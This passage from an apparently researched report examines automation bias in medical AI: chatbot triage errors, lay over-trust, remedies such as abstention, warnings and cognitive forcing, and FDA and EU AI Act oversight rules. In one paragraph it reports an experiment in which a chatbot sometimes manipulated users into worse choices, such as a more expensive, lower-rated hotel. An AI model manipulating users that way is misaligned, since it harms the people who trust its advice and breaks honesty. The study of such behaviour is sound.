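| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Patient-style wording with a free-text answer is closest to ordinary use, and it had the highest rate of missed emergencies. But other LLMs converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels, and every answer they scored as not urgent enough still recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see somebody that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judging models scored only the main recommendation, so this advice counted as a failure.

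About 60% of all the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information that the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. These results are more encouraging than those from the tests of abstention, in which models usually answered as if nothing were missing. These answers named the missing fact and explained what to do about it, but left the patient to obtain it and act on it. Nobody in these experiments had to do that, for example by finding a ketone meter late at night, so the results can't show how many people would.

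The models did worse when given only symptoms, which is the usual situation at home. In free text, they chose the correct urgency in 84.7% of cases with measurements such as lab results and 72.6% of cases without them. Calculated from the published counts, the share of judgements that were not urgent enough rose from about 5% with measurements to 14% without. The test design may explain part of this difference, because the original researchers removed the measurements from a case without changing its correct answer.

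Other recent tests also found that models differ widely. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

A chatbot's stated confidence does not help a patient tell which answers are wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. The test messages contained every fact needed to choose the right level of urgency, so the study did not measure confidence when a fact is missing. *CARE-Bench* (2026) notes that most such tests use a single message, so they can't measure whether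 a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

### Whether readers can tell accurate advice from inaccurate

Once a patient has an answer, the remaining safeguard is their own judgement. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay people judge written medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The figures here come from that preprint, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

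The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online platform where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, in which every participant read ten questions, each with a reply from a doctor or the AI.

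In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each reply and were right about half the time, which is about what chance would produce. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, they rated the replies without knowing the source and imagined what they would do if they had asked the question themselves. All the ratings below except the first are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

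| | Doctor's reply | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical care | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy answers slightly better than the low-accuracy ones, so they may have had some sense of the difference. But they considered 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, and their intended next steps did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', which might have made even the low-accuracy ones more convincing.

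The "low accuracy" group could include correct answers, since an answer with three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" fell into it even though no physician had rejected it. The physicians also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues compared physicians who knew the source with others who didn't, only those who knew it rated the AI's answers significantly below the doctors'. Physician bias may therefore have put some answers in the low-accuracy group, in which case the participants were right to accept them.

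The study is stronger evidence that lay people cannot easily recognise doubtful advice than that they would follow dangerous advice. Shekar and colleagues also did not ask participants whether the question contained enough information for anyone to answer it. A physician may have chosen "maybe" because the question lacked that information. The researchers acknowledge that a doctor would often ask for more context, which a single question and reply does not allow.

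### Who trusts the advice and who sees a clinician afterwards

Intentions in an experiment may not match what people do when they are ill. In an early 2026 poll, KFF found that 16% of US adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. Of all those who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it.

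Gallup found much less trust among recent users. According to PBS, about a third trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it, and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it. The answer options probably explain part of the gap, because someone with no strong feelings could easily choose "a fair amount" on KFF's scale.

Of the people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF that they later saw a doctor or other health care provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Seeing a clinician is the most thorough check available to most patients, since a clinician can examine them and order tests. But KFF did not ask whether the physical-health users who didn't see a provider needed to. Many had probably looked up something minor or asked for an explanation of a lab result.

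Younger adults were less likely to follow up with a clinician after using AI. Among those under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without seeing a clinician afterwards, so more than half of the users in this age group did not follow up. Over-trust may explain this, but so may limited access to care. Of the users under 30, 38% said a major reason for turning to AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

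KFF found that 41% of AI health users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. This could give the chatbot a better basis for its advice than a description of symptoms alone.

### What people would do without a chatbot

Whether a chatbot helps depends on what the person would otherwise have done. In KFF's poll, 19% of AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. In an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited in *CARE-Bench*, questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening, when many clinics are closed. For these people, the realistic alternative is often a web search, a relative's opinion or waiting.

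In Bean's trial, models given the full scenario recommended the right course of action 56% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for the control group. Patients who gave a model the full scenario and followed its advice would have chosen correctly about 13 percentage points more often than the control group, or more than 20 points with GPT-4o. Using a chatbot can also improve a later appointment. The president of the American Medical Association told PBS that patients who have used AI arrive with "more evolved questions than they used to have".

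But the trial also shows that a web search can compete with AI. The control group was better at identifying conditions and no worse at deciding what to do, often with the help of a free and carefully edited NHS website. People who don't know of such a site might find worse information. Comparing web search with AI is also becoming harder, because many search engines now put an AI-generated summary above the results. These summaries were still in limited use when Bean and colleagues collected their data.

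Whether a chatbot helps patients depends on what they would have done without it. Take a hypothetical group of 100 people having a medical emergency, 50 of whom would go to hospital without any advice. A chatbot persuades 15 of the others to go but wrongly reassures five who would have gone, so 60 go in total. The group is better off overall, although those five people are worse off. But if the same 100 people could have called a nurse who would have sent 90 of them to hospital, using the chatbot instead would mean that 30 fewer people got the care they needed.

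Bean's trial can't show how many people the chatbots helped and how many they misled. Equal accuracy with and without a chatbot could mean that the advice changed nobody's mind, or that it corrected some decisions and made just as many others wrong. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a human-first design, which records each person's decision before and after they see the advice.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine and planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses, according to Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople Large Language Model Collaboration*.

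## Designs and training meant to make users check

Suppose a hospital finds that its emergency doctors sometimes accept a decision-support tool's diagnosis of "muscle strain" for patients with chest pain who have not had an ECG. The hospital could set the tool to withhold advice when its confidence is low, mark doubtful advice in red, or hide the advice until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. It could also train the doctors, or have the tool point out that the ECG is missing. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on cases where the information was complete but the advice was wrong, so we often have to infer how well they work when information is missing.

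### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, a system abstains from giving advice unless its confidence reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors in the advice users see, but it leaves them more cases to decide alone.

Suppose a hypothetical system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 70 of those errors fall among the 300 cases where its confidence is lowest. Withholding advice in those 300 cases lowers the error rate of the advice users see from 10% to about 4%. But the withheld advice would have been right in 230 of the 300 cases, or 77%. A specialist who gets 85% of such cases right unaided is better off without the advice, while a junior doctor who gets 60% right would have done better by following it every time.

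*MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, argues that a system should hand a case to a clinician only if the clinician is likely to improve the result. It cites CoDoC, a method for choosing between an AI model's reading and the ordinary clinical workflow. CoDoC improved accuracy and reduced workload in screening.

Researchers usually test selective prediction by simulation. They collect the system's answers and clinicians' unaided answers to the same cases, then calculate the combined accuracy if clinicians decided only the cases on which the system abstained. This assumes that clinicians who know the system has abstained will decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

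Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is usually caused by pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, a chronic lung disease. Some patients have more than one of these diseases, and each disease needs its own treatment. The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the next six, a model scored how likely each disease was, and in three of those cases at least one score was potentially misleading. One randomly chosen group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially misleading scores, after confirming that they understood the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

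The table covers only the diseases for which the researchers had marked the score as potentially misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the misleading scores were withheld as when they were shown, and more in both cases than without AI. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which cites this experiment, is therefore too harsh in concluding that deferral relocates errors without removing them. The missed treatments still matter because, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.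 They compared each AI group with the cases decided without AI but did not report a significance test between the two AI groups, so the five-point gain in accuracy from withholding is uncertain.

Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that they understood it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases still shown came to mind more easily. If the model rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor who prescribes a diuretic already has an explanation for the breathlessness and may never consider antibiotics. Showing only part of the model's output would then have encouraged premature closure. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

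Experience with similar tools seemed to help. Among clinicians who had never used decision support at work, withholding left the rate of missed treatments 13 percentage points above the rate without AI, compared with 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

Withholding advice makes users decide for themselves, but it does not prompt them to check whether the information is sufficient. In the experiment, the abstention message gave no reason, so a clinician could not tell a hard case from one that lacked a test. The cases contained all the information needed for a diagnosis.

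Hospitals also could not copy the method directly. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, and in the simulated headache consultations, confidence did not fall as the histories got sparser. Yang and Wu cite another test, MedQAbstain, in which medical LLMs often answered even when abstaining was an explicit option. A confidence threshold could therefore let through advice given without a decisive fact.

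### How abstention affects the advice that remains

When a system sometimes withholds advice, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered first, saw any advice, and could then change their answer. The AI withheld advice from one group on two randomly selected decisions and gave the other group advice every time. The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

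The researchers classed roughly 25% of participants as experts, based on self-rated financial skill. In this group, acceptance was 53.3% with the selective adviser and 38.2% with the constant one. Among the other participants it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who feel competent find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, so they are more receptive when they get less advice.

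The comparison has some weaknesses. In the constant-advice group, the AI twice recommended another good option even if the participant had already chosen a good one, which may have irritated the more confident participants. The selective group had also read that the AI would give advice when it judged that advice would help. That description alone could have raised acceptance, and the experiment did not separate its effect from that of abstaining.

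If the result holds in medicine, abstention could reduce under-reliance among senior doctors, who tend to be more sceptical of AI advice. But all the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. In a clinic, doctors could also accept more advice that is wrong or unsupported. A doctor who knows that a tool abstains when its confidence is low could reasonably infer that its advice rests on enough information. Abstention would then discourage doctors from checking for missing information when the tool had failed to detect the gap.

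### Warnings on individual answers

A warning leaves the advice in place and indicates how much the user should doubt it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning with 72 physicians, all trained in using LLMs. The same team ran the earlier trial in which AI-trained physicians scored lower after receiving erroneous advice.

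Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

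The rating averaged the ratings of three LLMs. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the planned raters was also the adviser. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, according to the trial's abstract), so the true benefit could be substantial or close to zero. The score covered all six cases. If the warnings made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the three with flawed advice was about 15 points. But an orange light on sound advice might have led physicians to reject it, in which case the gain in the flawed cases was larger but partly offset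 by under-reliance in the others. Separate scores for sound and flawed advice would show whether this happened.

The trial tested the accuracy notice and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. The notice is easy to add and needs no other models, but it gives the same figure for every patient. The traffic light marks particular answers that may need checking. A third group with randomly coloured lights would have shown whether physicians used the information in the colours or read more carefully because they saw a warning.

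The deliberate errors probably made the warnings more accurate than they would be in practice. A model can often detect an error that a researcher has inserted into its answer, because the error conflicts with the case. It is less likely to detect its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar material may make the same ones. Green would be rare under the registered rule, since a single rating of 99% would turn the light orange. Doctors who see orange for nearly every patient may come to ignore it, just as they ignore drug alerts that are usually irrelevant.

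### Why agreement between models can mislead

A red light prompts the physician to check whether the advice is wrong. It may also reveal a missing fact, depending on the information available to the rating models.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they all read the same incomplete record, because their failures are not independent. If three models each overlooked a certain kind of error 20% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would overlook it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2³).

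Consider the woman with chest pain again, and suppose that three models all endorse "muscle strain". Before they agreed, her chance of having a heart attack was 3%, based on her story alone. After they agree, it is

(0.03 × a) ÷ (0.03 × a + 0.97 × b)

Here a is the chance that the models agree if she is having a heart attack, and b is the chance that they agree if she is not. The models have only her story, which is the same text in both cases, so a and b are equal and cancel out. Her chance of a heart attack stays at 3% however many models are asked, and at 3% she still needs the test.

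The same models might be more useful if prompted to identify which missing finding could change the advice. In the trial, they instead rated their confidence in the recommendation, and a high rating may only mean that "muscle strain" fits the patient's account well.

### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing means changing a task so that people must think it through rather than accept the first answer that comes to mind. Medicine and aviation used such methods before AI, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a team pauses to consider what else could explain the findings. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

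In their experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it failed, it recommended replacing a different ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then update it (a human-first order). Each participant tried two of the study's designs, and some participants worked without AI.

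| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall accuracy. On the meals the AI got wrong, people in the forcing conditions were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer human-first decisions to a short wait.

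Participants could catch the AI's mistake by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph, which showed what the AI had missed. Similarly, a patient can notice when a chatbot has overlooked one of her symptoms. But users cannot find an unrecorded ECG this way, and making them wait 30 seconds with the same incomplete note does not supply it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who trusted a design more, or would have liked to use it more often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey might choose the less safe design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off, in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people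 found frustrating. Forcing designs can also slow doctors down. With a 30-second wait per consultation, a doctor who consults a tool 40 times a day would spend 20 minutes waiting.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment, which was not medical, involved 150 people whose chatbot sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without any protection, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning displayed at the time lowered this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

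The forced reply had no demonstrated benefit, although the groups of about 30 people were too small to show that it did harm. The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention participants needed to judge the message. If so, asking busy clinicians to justify every decision could make them worse at reading the evidence.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If users make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, the advice cannot shape their first impression. In the dermatology experiments, participants who saw the advice first deferred to it more often, though final accuracy was about the same in either order. That is a reason to have users decide first where accepting a wrong answer is especially dangerous, but it is not evidence that this improves diagnoses overall.

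People can also become attached to their own first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, discusses research in which time pressure seemed to make people more likely to stick with whichever came first, the advice or their own decision. The paper also cites a comparison of different orders in which showing advice first seemed to balance speed and accuracy better when time was short.

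*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases by its strictest definition. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but when time was short, participants' answers seemed to shift further towards wrong advice. A forcing step that takes time from a hurried pathologist could therefore make some errors worse, although the experiment did not test such a step.

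These findings suggest using the human-first order selectively. It suits a clinic appointment or a planned scan better than a resuscitation, where an extra minute may do more harm than the errors it prevents. It also suits trainees, because the supervisor can see what they would have done without the tool.

When users assess a case before seeing the AI's advice, whether they check that the information is sufficient depends on what that first step requires. A doctor who has to work out the cause of a patient's chest pain may notice that there is no ECG. But the doctor may also write "muscle strain" based on the patient's story alone, see the tool give the same answer, and feel more certain. The system could ask about missing information directly, with a question such as "Which result could change your decision, and do you have it?" This proposal needs testing, and the experiment with forced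 written replies gives reason not to assume that it would work.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing because the system still gives users a single recommendation and only delays showing it. The explanation then supports that recommendation and does little to help users compare alternatives.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built eight kinds of cue, each giving doctors a separate piece of information to think with when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked 25 doctors to think aloud as they used the cues. Some cues showed unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done. In one design, a doctor could choose a treatment plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would later need a second-line drug.

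Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the case, and others led them to consider alternatives or settle on a plan. Physicians found a cue less useful if it repeated what they already knew or did not fit the decision they were making. The study examined how the cues influenced physicians' reasoning but did not establish that they made decisions more accurate. A cue about unusual features may highlight only what is already in the record.

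### Training users to check

Training aims to make users check without changing the system. The evidence for short courses is weak. In the erroneous-advice trial, physicians were misled even after a 20-hour course, though the course may have reduced the harm. In the later warning trial, everyone had training and warnings still raised their scores, so the training had left room for improvement.

Telling people to check is not enough either. The medical students in the prescribing experiment were told to double-check every alert, but they opened the drug reference in fewer than two thirds of scenarios. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how AI systems produce and explain their answers did not substantially change how much transparency a panel of hospital staff, patients and students required from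 a clinical tool. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured what people required, not whether they checked.

Practice may work better than instruction because users can see themselves make mistakes. Hayden and colleagues combined a lecture with a chatbot exercise in which 26 of 185 medical students became less accurate after consulting the AI. Discussing those 26 cases could teach students more than a general warning about AI errors. But the exercise was a pilot without an untrained comparison group, so it does not show whether students checked more carefully afterwards.

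Some evidence from outside medicine supports training users with deliberate system errors. In the process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which had 24 participants, those who saw the decision aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. In the cost-benefit model, seeing failures raises p, the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. Finding the cause of a failure could also raise d, the chance that a check reveals an error.

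Practice cases will probably affect what trainees learn to check. If every case is complete and every planted error contradicts something in the record, trainees will learn to look for contradictions. To learn to check for sufficiency, they also need cases where the advice fits everything on the screen but a decisive finding is missing. Other incomplete cases should lack only unimportant information, or trainees will learn to order a test every time.

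A supervisor can watch how a trainee checks advice and ask for reasons. This is most likely to help if the supervisor asks for the trainee's own diagnosis, and which findings are missing, before either of them looks at the tool. If both have already read the tool's diagnosis, such as "muscle strain", they may anchor on it. Supervision also takes a senior doctor's time, which would reduce any time the tool saves.

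### Skills that users lose or never learn

Checking requires skills that clinicians may use less when they have decision support. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. Patients, staff or workloads may also have changed over that time, so the decline alone does not prove that AI was the cause. But it fits the concern that people get worse at a task when they practise it less.

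Trainees face a different risk, which is that they may never learn the skill. An experienced endoscopist can compare the software's output with thousands of earlier examinations, but a trainee whose software has always drawn boxes around suspicious spots may have little practice searching the rest of the screen. Bjelogrlic and colleagues consider students and trainees especially vulnerable because they are still forming their habits of reliance. The endoscopy result doesn't test this, since it shows a decline in people who already had the skill.

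Under the cost-benefit model, the problem could sustain itself. The novice in the earlier example skips the check because its expected benefit of 2 is less than its cost of 3, and so doesn't learn from doing it. If supervised practice raised the novice's chance of finding an error from 20% to 50% and lowered the cost to 2, the expected benefit would rise to 5 and checking would become worthwhile.

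A hospital might therefore require trainees to check even when checking isn't worth the effort that day, because part of the benefit comes years later. It could have trainees handle some cases without AI, or decide before seeing the AI's advice in a set share of cases. Some patients might then miss out on the accuracy of good software, unless a senior doctor reviews the advice before anyone acts. To find out whether such a policy preserves skill, researchers would have to follow trainees for years and test them without AI.

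### Naming the missing fact

A missing-information prompt helps users check whether the information is sufficient more directly than the other remedies do. The system either prompts the user for a fact before giving advice or lists the missing facts beside the advice. Users don't have to remember everything a full assessment should contain, but they still have to judge whether a missing item matters and whether they can get it.

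Much of the evidence concerns models rather than users. MediQ and CRAFT-MD tested whether models could collect information from simulated patients. Yang and Wu criticise earlier research on abstention for not distinguishing what should happen after a model abstains. They separated asking for more evidence from handing the case to a clinician, but their experiment included no clinicians or patients.

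The Kenyan studies did measure users' decisions. In the 2024 review, the assistant's feedback could point out gaps in the history, examination or tests, and some clinical officers revised these after receiving it. The later randomised trial measured treatment decisions and what happened to patients.

Neither study isolated the effect of naming missing facts, because the assistant also commented on diagnosis and treatment. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same advice but list the missing facts for only one group. The Kenyan results show that clinicians sometimes act on feedback that includes such prompts, but not that the prompts made them better at recognising which missing facts mattered.

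Even when software catches most of the cases that lack important information, most of its prompts can be unnecessary. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases lack a decisive finding. The software flags 40 of those (80%), but it also flags 190 of the other 950 (20%). Only 40 of its 230 prompts, or 17%, are useful. A doctor who sees that about five out of six prompts are unnecessary will have good reason to ignore them. Halving the number of unnecessary prompts would raise the useful share to about 30%.

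The ten unflagged gaps in this example are also dangerous, because a doctor who usually sees a prompt when something is missing may assume that the case is complete when no prompt appears. Similarly, students in the prescribing experiment prescribed the dangerous medicine more often when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. Displaying a list of the items the system looked for could reduce this risk, because an ECG missing from the list would be easier to notice than an alert that never appeared.

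A useful prompt would name one or two missing findings and explain how each could change the decision. For example, it might read, "No ECG has been recorded. An abnormal result would mean emergency treatment instead of rest." A general request for "further clinical information" does not show why a test matters, and a list of 20 possible tests could lead doctors to order unnecessary ones. Designers could use the value-of-information calculation to rank the missing findings by how much they could improve the decision, although hospitals rarely have the exact probabilities and losses it requires.

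The prompt also has to suit its reader. An emergency doctor can order an ECG immediately, but a prompt for the woman at home has to include where to get one.

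## What regulators assume about the user's ability to check

US and EU rules on medical software both depend on someone being able to catch the software's mistakes. In the United States, some decision support is exempt from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI systems will have to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias. Neither rule requires the health professional or overseer to check any particular piece of medical advice.

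Suppose a man sees his family doctor after four months of low back pain. The clinic's software uses his recorded symptoms and examination findings to recommend exercise and painkillers instead of a referral to a spine specialist. The recommendation fits his record, but the record leaves out the prostate cancer that another hospital treated six years ago. Cancer can spread to the spine, so a doctor who knew about it would probably order a scan.

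### The US exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exemption. Decision support qualifies only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
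2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

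The first criterion excludes image classifiers for mammograms and moles, as well as software that interprets ECG tracings. Software that uses a clinician's written report of the tracing could still qualify. The term "health professional" covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, including practical nurses and technologists.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, so its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

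### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, so developers can meet the legal criteria in other ways. The table compares the new guidance with the 2022 wording, as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA guidance clinical decision support software*.

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
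|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA's examples allow some long-term scores but not a prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
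| Causes of automation bias | A single answer, and too little time | Too little time |
| Description of the algorithm | Its logic or methods | The general approach, in enough detail for the intended user |
| Missing input data | The output should show it | The output should show it |

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA argued that people who see a single answer are more likely to accept it and may be less likely to look for additional information. The FDA has since removed this argument, which was the guidance's clearest warning that users may not check whether the information is sufficient. But requiring a list of options may not have protected users much, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list.

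The new policy on single recommendations depends on a judgement that only one option is appropriate, and the National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge this. In one of the FDA's examples, software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But improbable alternatives can still matter. In the earlier chest-pain calculation, a test was worthwhile even if the chance of a heart attack was only 1%.

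The FDA would not extend this policy to urgent chest pain, but its examples include software that recommends a single course of care for chronic low back pain. For the man with back pain, exercise and painkillers may look like the only appropriate option because his record leaves out the cancer. The software can't establish that only one option is appropriate unless it has enough information to rule out the others.

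### Inputs, urgency and patients

The FDA recommends that developers describe:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant
- how the developer built and tested it, and on what data
- what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The last item is a version of the missing-information prompt. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces an example in which software that lists treatments for kidney failure also indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another example, software suggests follow-up for patients with COPD based on their age and daily steps, and notes how many days have no step count. By contrast, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because it does not adequately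 disclose what information it used.

These disclosures work best for software with a fixed list of inputs. If the back-pain software lists previous cancer as an input and that field is empty, it can alert the doctor. But if the developer never put cancer on the list, the software could report that nothing is missing. The FDA also says that recommendations should be based on inputs that "do not omit material information", which could cover an incomplete list, but it does not explain how a developer should decide what is material for a particular patient. The problem is harder for a chatbot, which has no fixed list of inputs.

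The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because professionals are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion and gives the example of software that uses ECG reports and blood results to identify possible heart attacks. The hospital tool that suggested "muscle strain" would probably be a device for the same reason. But people don't always check even when they have time. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit and still often left the drug reference unopened.

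Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers can't use the exemption, because the third criterion requires that the recommendations go to a health professional. The FDA still doesn't review every health app, because under its other policies it chooses not to enforce device rules for some software. Whether software counts as a device also depends on its intended use. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant could argue that it is not a medical device, even if many people ask it about chest pain.

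### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider, usually the developer, must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
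- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (such as a hospital) to put in place, or both. Article 14 does not specify how to make people aware of automation bias or mention missing patient information. The back-pain software could lack the decisive fact even while working exactly as designed, with no fault for an overseer to detect.

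*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines why the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how much time they have for each patient.

Article 14 requires an actual check only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Medical advice has no equivalent rule. Requiring two people to verify every recommendation would be impractical in most clinics, but the biometric rule shows that lawmakers can require a check as well as the ability to make one.

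### Which medical systems Article 14 covers, and when

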